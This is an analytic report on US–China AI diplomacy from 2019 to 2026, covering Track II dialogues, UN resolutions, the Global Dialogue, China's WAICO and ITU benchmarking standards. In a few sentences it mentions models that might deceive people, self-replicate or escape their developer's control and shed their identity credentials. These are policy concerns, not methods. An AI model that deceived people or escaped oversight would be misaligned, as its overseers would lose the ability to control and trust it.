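In October 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Xiao's centre at Tsinghua started a dialogue on AI. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* calls it the most durable channel between the two countries on the subject and counts twelve rounds of talks. According to Hass and Kahl, in *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the participants wanted to learn how each side decides to use AI in national security systems and whether both might accept common limits. Colin Kahl had been the Pentagon's head of policy under Biden.

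The talks are closed to the public, and the group has published little compared with the time it has spent. In December 2020 the leaders of the two delegations, John Allen and Fu Ying, wrote in the magazine *Noema* that they had discussed which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack. Several members, including Kahl and Xiao, spoke at a public event that Brookings (2025) held ten days before Trump's inauguration.

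David Edelman, a former White House official now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described the dialogue to Hass in Geneva in June 2026, after sharing a stage with Xiao at a UN conference on AI and security. In the recording, published by the Brookings Institution, he said that the talks rested on "mutual interest" rather than trust. He said officials have no time for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies, so outsiders can do that work and explore where policies might overlap. Governments can then use or ignore the ideas with "total deniability". Edelman hoped the participants had better ideas than diplomats, but did not claim they had better access. Hass added that some rounds seemed to achieve nothing, while others moved forward suddenly.

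Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* states that the dialogue helped lay the groundwork for the Geneva talks. This is plausible, since by 2024 the dialogue had given experts on both sides more than four years of practice. But the dialogue was about national security, and neither defence ministry was listed as attending the Geneva talks. The Lima sentence is closer to the dialogue's subject, but American officials had themselves been asking for it. Neither Edelman nor Hass named a government decision that came out of the dialogue. Its influence is hard to establish because the dialogue was deniable, and an official who borrowed an idea from it would have no reason to admit it.

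### Scientists and other unofficial groups

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading computer scientists and governance experts, mainly from China and the West. Participants include Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua. Unlike the Brookings group, the Dialogues publish a signed statement after each meeting, and these statements have become fairly specific.

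In Beijing in March 2024 the participants proposed red lines for AI. For example, no system should help design weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Venice that September they asked governments to plan together for emergencies and to each set up an authority that could detect and respond to AI incidents. In Shanghai in July 2025 they called for verifiable red lines and for developers to show that a system was safe before deploying it.

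Some signatories have access to officials. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who signed the Beijing statement, chairs a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI governance. In September 2025 a revised Chinese safety framework gave more attention to loss of control, as the scientists had wanted, but its drafters could have taken that concern from many other sources. The Shanghai meeting ended a day before Li presented China's action plan, too late to have had much influence on it. Neither government has adopted the red lines.

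Other dialogues are less well known. Within a week of the Geneva talks, DefenseScoop (2024) reported on a meeting of American and Chinese AI experts in Thailand. Another dialogue, on the digital economy, held its eighth round in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Busan. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) sets out the participants' agreed positions. Kimmel reports that Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, has counted twelve unofficial dialogues between China and the West.

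Geopolitechs, whose author has joined some of these exchanges, found that the two sides still meant different things by "AI safety". The Chinese participants mostly talked about chip restrictions, content rules and copyright, while the Americans talked about models that might deceive people or escape control. Some American experts suggested joint testing, including tests of how much a model helps with biology. Chinese experts worried that joint tests could be used to gather intelligence on their companies.

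China Focus argues that these exchanges survived Trump's return because they had never depended on political leaders, unlike climate cooperation, which shrank when Washington withdrew its support in his first term. That independence also means no official has to act on them. Sullivan considers them valuable but no substitute for talks between governments. American experts in these meetings called for incident reporting and cross-border information sharing. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on an incident channel, though they may have taken the idea from their own talks at Woodside rather than from the experts.

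## UN resolutions and AI summits, 2023 to 2026

While their bilateral talks lapsed, the United States and China kept meeting at the United Nations and at international AI summits. In 2023 and 2024 they accepted the same general texts. By the autumn of 2025 the Trump administration was rejecting global governance of AI outright, while China continued to call the UN the right place for it.

### Bletchley and the General Assembly resolutions of 2024

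The summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where Britain hosted governments and companies to discuss the most advanced models. The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, whose signatories recognised that such models could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or accident. The declaration gave developers a strong responsibility for safety but did not define which models needed testing or what a developer should do if one failed.

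The Bletchley meeting had more practical effect than this wording suggests. Kerry (2024), in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN’s blueprint*, traces the safety institutes of Britain, the United States, Japan and several other countries to that meeting and the Seoul summit that followed. These institutes later met in San Francisco without China.

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, adopted a resolution that the United States had drafted. Its supporters promised to seek global consensus on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, narrow the technical gap between countries and respect human rights. Lynch (2024) reported in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* that more than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on capacity-building, or helping countries that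 lack the computers, data, skills or institutions to use AI well. The United States joined the consensus. Neither resolution is legally binding.

Both governments had reasons to support the other's resolution. As Kerry observed, each resolution put development first, which mattered most to many member states. Washington wanted those countries to adopt its language on safety and rights, and Beijing wanted them to see China as championing their access to AI. A government that objected would have seemed to oppose either safe AI or help for poor countries, and would have gained little, because neither resolution required it to do anything new.

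Vague wording made agreement easier. The American resolution supports trustworthy AI but does not explain how to tell whether a system is trustworthy, so American and Chinese officials could both support it even if they disagreed about whether a trustworthy model should censor its answers. The Chinese resolution calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment but does not name export controls. Chinese diplomats could quote that phrase against American limits on chip sales, and American diplomats could reply that security measures are not discrimination. Neither resolution covers military AI or obliges a rich country to pay a particular sum.

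### American doubts about new UN bodies

The Biden administration had promoted the March resolution partly to set limits on the UN's role. In October 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres had set up an advisory body of experts on AI. By March 2024 they were proposing several new institutions, including a scientific panel that would report every six months, a yearly high-level meeting on AI governance and a global fund starting with $10 billion. The experts thought it too early for an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

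In April Lynch saw a confidential paper that American diplomats had circulated at the UN. The diplomats called any proposals for new panels, funds or other mechanisms "premature". They doubted that scientists on a panel could agree on technical questions, and thought a new forum might duplicate old ones. They preferred that existing agencies deal with AI in their own fields, with the Food and Agriculture Organization, for instance, looking at food security. They also warned other governments not to read the March resolution as a request for new agencies. The ITU and UNESCO had their own reasons to agree. According to diplomats, officials at the two agencies complained that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, was proposing work the agencies already did.

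Kerry, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, made a fuller version of this argument in August. He thought 193 governments with very different interests would move slowly. Smaller groups had already produced results, such as the code of conduct for AI developers from the G7, a group of rich democracies. He also objected to the comparison with the UN's climate panel, because climate scientists share a vast stock of observations, whereas only a fairly small group of experts has most of the data about AI. He wanted the UN to focus on access and skills.

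Small groups probably work faster, but China is not in the G7, so a G7 code could become a norm between the United States and China only if China chose to follow it.

In September 2024 the UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. It provided for a scientific panel and, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* (2025), a global dialogue on AI governance. The United States and China both joined the consensus. The United States thus accepted two institutions of a kind that its diplomats had called premature five months earlier, though neither could make rules. The proposed fund made less progress. Negotiators had cut its starting target from $10 billion to $100 million in their April draft, and in July 2026 Guterres was still preparing his recommendations for it.

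### From doubt to rejection

The next summit took place in Paris in February 2025, three weeks after Trump returned to office. Its statement dealt mainly with inclusive and sustainable AI, whereas the Bletchley summit had discussed catastrophic risks. In July the new administration published the action plan in which it accused the UN and the ITU of promoting burdensome regulation.

Even so, the United States did not block the next UN text. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Any member could have asked for a vote. The United States may have thought the two bodies too weak to be worth opposing, and it would probably have lost a vote.

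The Scientific Panel has 40 experts and two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The panel reports on evidence once a year. The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days, held in Geneva or New York. Its subjects include safe AI, capacity gaps, human rights, open-source software and how to make national rules compatible, according to Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2025). Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) called the new arrangements a symbolic triumph but "mostly powerless". The resolution excludes military uses and provides no means of enforcement. The UN office that supports both bodies apparently depends on voluntary funding, including from technology companies, so some experts doubt that the office can stay independent.

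The United States made its opposition explicit in September, when governments launched the Dialogue in New York. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, only the United States pushed back, and Kratsios seemed sceptical even of voluntary compacts.

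Kratsios went further in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, where he led the American delegation to the fourth main AI summit, after those in Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, as quoted in AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He spoke before the leaders' statement came out, so his remark doesn't show whether Washington endorsed it. An Indian minister later listed the summit's principles as human oversight, human rights and preventing misuse, none of which requires a central regulator.

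| Text | United States | China | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Which models need testing, and what follows if one fails |
| General Assembly resolution on trustworthy AI, March 2024 | Drafted it | Co-sponsored | How to judge whether a system is trustworthy |
| General Assembly resolution on capacity-building, July 2024 | Joined the consensus | Drafted it | Who pays, and whether export controls are discriminatory |
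| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Joined the consensus | Joined the consensus | How the new AI bodies would work |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Not verified | Not verified | How governments would carry it out |
| Resolution 79/325, creating the Panel and the Dialogue, August 2025 | Joined the consensus | Joined the consensus | Long-term funding |
| General Assembly vote on the Panel's members | Not verified | Not verified | Not applicable: an appointment |
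| New Delhi summit statement, February 2026 | Not verified | Not verified | How governments would carry it out |

The Biden and Trump administrations both wanted to keep the UN from regulating AI. Biden's still saw some use in the General Assembly, where it gathered more than 120 countries behind American wording on safety. The Trump administration has focused on groups that it leads. In June 2026 the State Department held a summit of Pax Silica, its initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that 34 other countries signed a statement on AI opportunities there with the United States. The administration is therefore willing to sign general international texts on AI, at least when it has chosen the participants.

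### China's case for the UN

When negotiations on the compact opened in April 2024, a Chinese diplomat called for the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI. He said the process should respect national sovereignty, be led by member states and be based on consensus. China has used similar language since, including in its readout from the Geneva talks.

The argument appeals to governments that had no part in writing the existing rules. Guterres's advisers examined seven major sets of AI rules and principles from outside the UN and found that only the G7 members belonged to all seven, while 118 countries belonged to none. Kerry replied that it was natural for the countries with the most advanced AI to take the lead. That explains how the rules came about, but it gives the governments of those 118 countries little reason to accept them. At the Global Dialogue in July 2026, Pakistan's technology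 minister asked for a voice in writing the rules, and the minister from the Maldives asked the leading countries to build AI "as a bridge, not as a wall".

Critics suspect that China favors the UN because it expects to win there. Each state has one vote, and developing countries are a large majority. According to Chatham House, China worked with the G77, the main group of developing countries, to promote strict sovereignty and non-interference during the negotiations on the compact. Civil society groups warned at the time that Beijing was using the negotiations to advance a state-controlled internet.

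The voting numbers probably matter less than critics fear, because a General Assembly majority cannot bind the United States, which has also won votes there. China itself asked for decisions by consensus, which would prevent other countries from simply outvoting Washington. A more serious objection is that a process led by member states weakens the role of companies, engineers and rights groups, many of which are the most likely to object to surveillance or censorship. American governments have generally wanted these groups to help shape the rules, as they did in the Dubai dispute over the internet. Beijing did not fully get its way on this, because the August 2025 resolution opened the Global Dialogue to companies and civil society.

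### The first Global Dialogue

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. They had a mandate to discuss AI governance and share experience, and they negotiated no rules.

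The organisers had spent six months collecting views and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a UN press release. Most other groups put safety first. The submissions were voluntary, so they may not be representative as a poll would be. A government with few data centres and engineers may worry most about having no AI industry at all, whereas a researcher or a rights group is freer to worry about what the systems do. Indonesia's minister summed up her government's view as "capacity before compliance".

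This ranking makes the Dialogue an awkward place to agree on limits for dangerous models. Few of the governments present have a company that builds such models, and many want easier access to them. These governments could see a rule that slowed the release of open-weight models, for example, as a rich country's excuse for keeping the technology to itself.

Guterres nevertheless put safety first among the four priorities in his opening speech (United Nations, *Setting the Scene*). He wanted common minimum requirements for the most advanced systems and common methods for evaluating their risks, and he proposed that companies pledge to test any system children can access. His other priorities were human rights, capacity, and disclosure of the energy and water that AI uses. He also called for a ban on autonomous weapons, but acknowledged that the Dialogue covered only civilian AI.

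#### The Scientific Panel's preliminary report

The Panel had published its preliminary report a week earlier. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The UN selected them from more than 2,600 candidates through an open call and a review, and the General Assembly then voted on the list. The members had about three months to write the report, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

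The experts warned that safeguards were not keeping up with what AI can do. They found no robust way to evaluate autonomous AI agents, and described existing harms, such as the spread of AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They also counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI around the world. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) highlights their finding that this governance is largely voluntary and takes place mostly inside companies.

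Participants in a Brookings discussion that July thought the report had widened the UN's attention beyond capacity-building to safety and security. They also noted that it covered many of the same risks as the separate International AI Safety Report, including biosecurity and the effects of AI on jobs. This overlap is encouraging, but Bengio leads both projects, so it is weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected groups would be. Jason Tucker and four colleagues argued in *Tech Policy Press* on 8 July that the report did not establish the Panel's independence.

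The Panel's evidence could still help Washington and Beijing. If they disagreed over whether a certain kind of agent was dangerous, they could refer to an assessment that neither had written. But the Panel has no more power than the UN agencies to inspect a laboratory.

#### What the American and Chinese delegations said

Katie Strickland spoke for the United States on the second afternoon. In the automatic transcript published as United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, she talked mostly about the benefits of adopting AI quickly. She said that companies understood where the technology was heading and governments did not, so voluntary cooperation between them was "the only AI security approach agile enough" to work without stifling innovation. She offered to share American AI with partner countries and hoped this would become an occasion for "bilateral diplomacy".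 Her tone was milder than Kratsios's in New Delhi, but she proposed no task for the UN.

The Chinese ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke on the first day in a session on bridging AI divides. According to his mission's account, published by EIN Presswire as *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), Jia again called the UN the main channel and asked for a focus on capacity-building. He defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products independently "without being coerced into taking sides", and invited everyone to the coming conference in Shanghai.

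Strickland and Jia were competing for the same audience. She promoted the full range of American AI technology, and he assured governments that they could buy from someone else. In these accounts, neither proposed a way to test advanced models or report accidents, the subjects on which the two countries most need each other's cooperation. Two months later, their governments discussed accident reporting in bilateral talks.

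#### The co-chairs' summary

The Dialogue ended without a negotiated declaration. The two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary of what they had heard. No government signed it or voted on it, so it is not evidence that the United States or China accepted its contents.

UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four "areas of emerging convergence" from the summary:

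- AI holds great promise for development, but countries must weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and particularly the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
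- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a "distinctive convening platform" for the work.

These points are broad enough that almost any delegation could accept them. The last bears most directly on the dispute between Washington and Beijing, and the co-chairs worded it carefully. A platform for meetings is a smaller role than the "main channel" China wants, but a larger one than Kratsios seemed willing to allow. Xinhua reported a firmer result, writing that the Dialogue had called for an inclusive and collaborative "global AI governance system".

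The meeting also produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives without creating a world regulator. Costa Rica suggested that interested governments aim to make their systems minimally compatible by 2027. They could use the same terms, classify risks in comparable ways and report incidents in formats that others could read. Chatham House thought this achievable among countries outside the US-China rivalry, but pointed out that the UN could not use it to bind the United States or China. The two might still find some of the results useful. If dozens of countries agreed on one definition of an AI incident, American and Chinese officials would have a neutral text to start from when they argued about their own.

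The United Nations has scheduled the next Dialogue for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, with South Korea's ambassador as a co-chair. Participants at the Brookings discussion noted that the current mandate covers only that one more meeting, while the Panel has three years. Several saw the Geneva meeting as a real opportunity for developing countries. But they doubted that the UN would achieve much of substance that autumn unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific issue, such as how to respond when an open-weight model causes an incident.

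### Shanghai, ten days later

The World AI Conference opened in Shanghai on 17 July, ten days after the Geneva Dialogue closed and just over a week after the ITU's AI for Good summit began. China holds the conference every year and has combined it with a high-level meeting on AI governance. In 2026 Xi Jinping gave the keynote speech for the first time. Guterres attended, as did the president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand.

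China published the result as a chair's statement, so again no other government had to sign it. Beijing Review's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting* (2026) resembles the Geneva summary in its concern for developing countries, but puts more weight on industry. Its first points cover company-led innovation, the use of AI throughout the economy, open-source software and data flows. In the statement, China also complains of an "unfair distribution of power", without naming the country it has in mind.

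Xi also spoke in his speech of the risk of losing control of AI. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of comments by specialists, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies described this as his first known mention of that danger for AI specifically. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". She argued that Chinese leaders had treated the risks of advanced models as distant while their own models lagged, and now had to take them more seriously. American officials had made little progress on loss of control at the Geneva talks in 2024.

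Arcesati herself was more cautious, and did not think the speech showed that Chinese leaders shared the worries of Western safety researchers. In Chinese policy, "control" can also mean political control or freedom from foreign technology. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) write in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that people close to China's regulators told them "safety" there still mainly meant security and control of information, and that few laboratories gave priority to loss of control. Xi's words may change this over time, since Chinese agencies look to his speeches for direction, but in July 2026 they had not yet influenced most of the people who build or inspect the models.

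The same visitors did find some interest in joint work. Several people they met favoured an international standard for safety evaluation, perhaps linked to the UN and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Guterres's advisers had set that idea aside in 2024. Speakers at one session suggested countries could cooperate without trusting each other if they shared a vocabulary for incidents and recognised each other's tests. They cited the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as a precedent. These were private views or conference proposals, and none had become Chinese policy.

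#### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The main institutional result was the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. On 16 July, the day before the conference opened, 29 countries signed an agreement to found it. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it at the 2025 conference. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and the other reported founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Serbia and Cuba. No major Western democracy joined. WAICO refers to the principles of the UN Charter but is independent of the UN.

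China's enthusiasm for WAICO is hard to reconcile with its insistence that the UN should be the main channel. Graylin and colleagues describe two readings. In the competitive reading, China wants its own body to set standards and tie developing countries to Chinese technology before the UN produces anything binding. In the friendlier reading, WAICO's plans for training and access to computing power closely match the fund that Guterres has proposed, and the two could work together. Graylin and colleagues judge that China's intentions are competitive but that WAICO's actual programme fits the friendlier reading, and they recommend that outsiders engage with it.

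So far the programme is modest. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, and cooperation centres with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. WAICO had not yet produced a substantial work plan when the visitors wrote. Participants at the Brookings discussion noted how few African countries had signed, and described WAICO as more about appearances than clear commitments. They thought China had done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing open-weight models than through diplomacy. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China wrote for DigiChina that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies had not been very successful. She thought this offer was more attractive than most, because many developing countries cannot afford the leading American models, but she wanted to see a wider range of members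 before calling it a success.

Beijing may also restrict access to its own AI. In July Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models. If China withheld its best models from other countries, its promise of open access would be worth less to WAICO's members, and it would be doing something close to what it condemns Washington for doing.

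At least one government has avoided choosing between the two camps. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June, and its president was in Shanghai in July, when the country reportedly became a founding member of WAICO.

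## The ITU's work on AI standards, 2025 to 2026

The United States and China both belong to the ITU, although the United States is not in WAICO and China is not in Pax Silica. The ITU's members kept writing AI standards while the two governments argued over where to govern the technology. By March 2026, the ITU had finished or was working on more than 470 AI standards and related publications, according to its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). Many of them cover telecommunications, including the use of machine learning to balance network traffic or predict call quality. A newer group covers foundation models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products. These standards come closest to what Washington and Beijing would need for a common way to test advanced AI.

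### A standard for comparing models

On 16 March 2025 ITU members approved Recommendation F.748.44, which explains how to benchmark foundation models. Benchmarking means giving models the same tasks and comparing their scores. Stokel-Walker reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026) that the Recommendation's supporters describe it as the first international standard of this kind.

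ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025) states that its purpose is to compare models fairly. Developers could use the results to improve their models, and buyers could use them to choose products. The document's table of contents lists six qualities to test: understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. Robustness usually means that a model still works when its input contains mistakes or tricks. Other clauses cover the test data, tools and method. Software does some of the marking and people do the rest. ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment* describes the data as a mix of multiple-choice and subjective questions at several levels of difficulty.

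A health ministry choosing a chatbot to answer patients' questions might follow the standard by assembling questions for each of the six qualities and putting them to every model on offer. Software could mark the multiple-choice answers, and doctors could judge the rest. A second ministry following the same steps would test the same qualities but might rank the models differently if it chose harder questions or stricter doctors.

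None of the six qualities in F.748.44 is a dangerous ability, such as the hacking that CAISI tested in GLM-5.2. A model could do well on all six and also be very good at breaking into a power grid. A high score for reasoning might even be a reason to worry, since a model that reasons well is probably a better hacker. F.748.44 helps buyers decide whether a model is good enough, but the United States and China would need a standard for judging whether a model is too dangerous to release.

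The drafting was quick for the ITU. The agency registered the project in June 2024 and gave it to Study Group 21, which handles multimedia. The editor's final draft is dated 21 January 2025 (ITU, 2025), and the study group consented to it three days later. Members then approved it in about seven weeks under the fast procedure for technical texts. Evidently no government objected that the text had policy implications.

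The ITU names four editors, Xu Han, Sun Li, Yuntao Wang and Qing Liu, but not their employers. Names are poor evidence of whose interests a drafter represents, and the leadership of the later testing work is better evidence of Chinese involvement.

It is also hard to tell who uses the standard. The ITU's public descriptions give no sign that a leading laboratory has adopted it. Its public summary does not name any American or Chinese developer that has tested a model against the standard, although an appendix to the standard describes use cases. A company could have run the tests without telling the ITU.

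### The testing system and its Chinese leadership

F.748.44 describes how to test a model but doesn't supply the questions, software or staff, so its supporters are building a testing system based on it, which they describe as global public infrastructure for AI evaluation. In July 2026 they launched an international initiative to develop the system jointly. According to Stokel-Walker, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) leads this work. CAICT is a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, one of the ministries that attended the Geneva talks.

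The ITU has also approved companion standards. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* reports that members approved F.748.77, a general framework for assessing foundation models, in December 2025, and that the agency published it in March 2026. It adds security to the qualities an assessor should consider. Another standard, for models that handle sound and images as well as text, uses measures such as word error rate, the share of words a speech system gets wrong. A further project covers speed, including how long a user waits for the first part of an answer. All three cover ordinary aspects of product quality that a buyer would want to know about.

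CAICT's position could matter more than the wording of the standards. The organisation that runs a testing system chooses, or at least proposes, the questions and decides when to replace those that have already appeared in models' training data. It might include many questions in Chinese for good reasons, and Chinese models might then score higher. It also learns a lot about each product it tests.

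American laboratories would probably be wary of this and might fear that the tests would be used to gather intelligence, as Chinese experts feared when Americans suggested joint testing. CAICT could test an American chatbot's general knowledge through the public website. But it would need the developer's help to test everything a model can do with its safeguards off, and it is hard to imagine OpenAI giving that help to a Chinese ministry's institute, or Washington allowing it. A jointly run system might reduce the suspicion if enough other countries took part, but in July 2026 it had only just started.

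### The AI for Good summit of July 2026

The ITU launched the evaluation initiative at AI for Good, a summit it has organised with other UN agencies since 2017. The 2026 summit took place in Geneva in the same week as the Global Dialogue. Politicians and company heads spoke on the main stage, while engineers met in workshop rooms.

#### Robots and agents

The workshops featured two new focus groups. An ITU focus group is a temporary group, open to non-members, that explores a subject and gives its findings to a study group. It cannot approve a Recommendation, but its reports often become the first draft of one.

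The first group deals with embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a robot or another physical machine. Stokel-Walker reports that its leaders are Chinese and that it will next meet in Hangzhou, China. Some form of the group existed before July, since Bogdan-Martin listed it in her March report under the study group that produced F.748.44.

The other group studies how to verify the identity of AI agents. An agent that books a flight or moves money has to show the airline or bank whom it is acting for and what that person has allowed it to do. The group's backers include the Chinese companies Huawei and China Mobile, but also the French company Thales and the governments of France and South Korea. The ITU's security study group had separately begun work on threats from agents and on managing their identities.

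Of the ITU's AI projects, this one is the most clearly relevant to the risks that the United States and China discuss. If agents carried a standard credential, an engineer who found an American agent in a Chinese network could look up its operator and ask why it was there. That would help if the agent had got there by accident, but much less if it had escaped its developer's control and dropped the credential, or if an attacker had forged one.

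#### The commission

Bogdan-Martin announced the AI for Good Global Commission with President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, chief executive of the American software company Salesforce. Its more than 40 members include heads of state, UN officials and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. Neither the American nor the Chinese government joined. They had little need of the commission because the United States had already told the Global Dialogue that it preferred voluntary cooperation with companies, and China was about to found its own organisation in Shanghai.

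The commission's task is to widen access to AI, build trust and narrow the gap between connected and unconnected countries, but it has no power to make rules. The ITU modelled it on the Broadband Commission, which it set up with UNESCO in 2010 to promote internet access. About a quarter of the world's people are still offline, which Stokel-Walker takes as a sign of how little voluntary initiatives can do. That is a little harsh, because roughly seven in ten people were offline in 2010, though phone companies built most of the networks since then and would have built many of them without a commission.

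Critics objected more to the commission's membership. In ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), campaigners and academics welcomed the commission but asked for meaningful participation by civil society, which had no seat on it. Sonia Livingstone, a child safety researcher at the London School of Economics who signed the letter, argued that groups working with vulnerable people are the quickest to hear when AI harms those people. A commission without such groups may still raise money and attract ministers, but it would be poorly placed to learn about these harms.

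#### What the ITU's deputy head said

Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy secretary-general, told a panel that binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. He said the remaining options were "national frameworks applied globally" and company policies that reach users wherever they live. For example, a company could follow a European law in every market, or apply its own rules about medical advice to all of its chatbot's users.

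This was a panel remark, not an ITU decision, but it carries some weight because agency officials seldom play down what their agency might achieve. Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, said nearly as bluntly that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of the ITU's standards bureau, was more hopeful. He argued that international standards were the most practical place to begin cooperating on AI governance, since governments had failed to agree on much else. F.748.44 fits his argument, but members may have approved it so easily because it required nothing difficult of them.

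### The Doha conference

The ITU's member states met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026 for their Plenipotentiary Conference, which is held every four years. They could have given the agency a clearer role in AI safety, or ordered it to limit its work to telecommunications.

#### The starting point

The members' previous instructions on AI date from their 2022 conference in Bucharest, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. ITU's *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), known as Resolution 214, is cautious. It tells the agency to work on building networks that can support AI and on using AI to make networks more efficient. It also calls for training and information sharing, particularly for developing countries, and repeatedly confines the work to the ITU's mandate.

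The resolution does not mention safety tests or dangerous models. It refers to AI standards only in connection with the work of other organisations, including UNESCO and the joint committee of ISO and IEC. A standard for testing how well a chatbot reasons fits the 2022 text poorly, since such a test has little to do with making networks efficient. The standards sector could rely on more recent instructions. In 2024 its assembly in New Delhi agreed eight new resolutions and made AI one of its priorities, according to eTrade for all's *New global agreements on AI, metaverse and sustainability* (2024). MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development* describes the development sector's 2025 resolution on technical help and training, which Egypt proposed.

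#### What governments proposed

The American proposals seem to have been mostly about matters other than AI. ITU's *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) lists 14 addenda that the United States had submitted by 25 October. One title refers to the processing of satellite filings, and another to changes to a resolution on internet policy. No title mentions Resolution 214, although one addendum has no descriptive title. The United States might also have made proposals through its regional group, since most proposals reach the conference that way, according to Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026).

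China had shown its interest in ITU work on AI safety through a regional group. *New Res (AI)*, a common proposal from the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity, called for a resolution on standards "to ensure Artificial Intelligence safety and trustworthiness" in telecommunications. A representative with a China Telecom address led the work, with help from India, Malaysia and Iran. Because the proposal concerned the standards sector, it is better evidence of what China and its neighbours wanted from the ITU than of what they asked for in Doha. Like Resolution 214, it was limited to telecommunications.

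While drafting an opinion on AI for an ITU policy forum in 2025, governments disagreed even over which UN texts to mention. Britain asked to delete a reference to the General Assembly's resolution on AI capacity-building, which China had written. Russia asked to add a reference to the UN's 1948 resolution on human rights, according to the ITU draft. Such references are not binding, but a government can cite them later as proof that the ITU has accepted an idea.

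The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, supported ITU studies of AI that stayed within the agency's technical remit and did not repeat work by other bodies. It opposed a wider role for the ITU in running the internet, and a new conference to renegotiate the treaty that had split members in Dubai in 2012. It expected no changes in Doha to the Constitution and Convention, the two treaties that define the ITU's powers.

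#### What members decided

On 12 November, ITU member states re-elected Bogdan-Martin, an American, with 164 of the 173 votes cast, according to Business News This Week's *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General* (2026). She won easily even though the American action plan of 2025 had criticised the ITU. During her first term, Chinese institutions took charge of the evaluation initiative and the robotics group, which weakens the idea that the secretary-general's nationality decides which country leads the technical work.

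The closing statement, as IT-Online published it, lists AI among the agreed priorities. Members want the ITU to promote "the secure and interoperable use of AI technologies" and to support international AI standards and best practices that make communications more efficient and resilient. They also want the ITU to help developing countries build the skills to benefit from AI.

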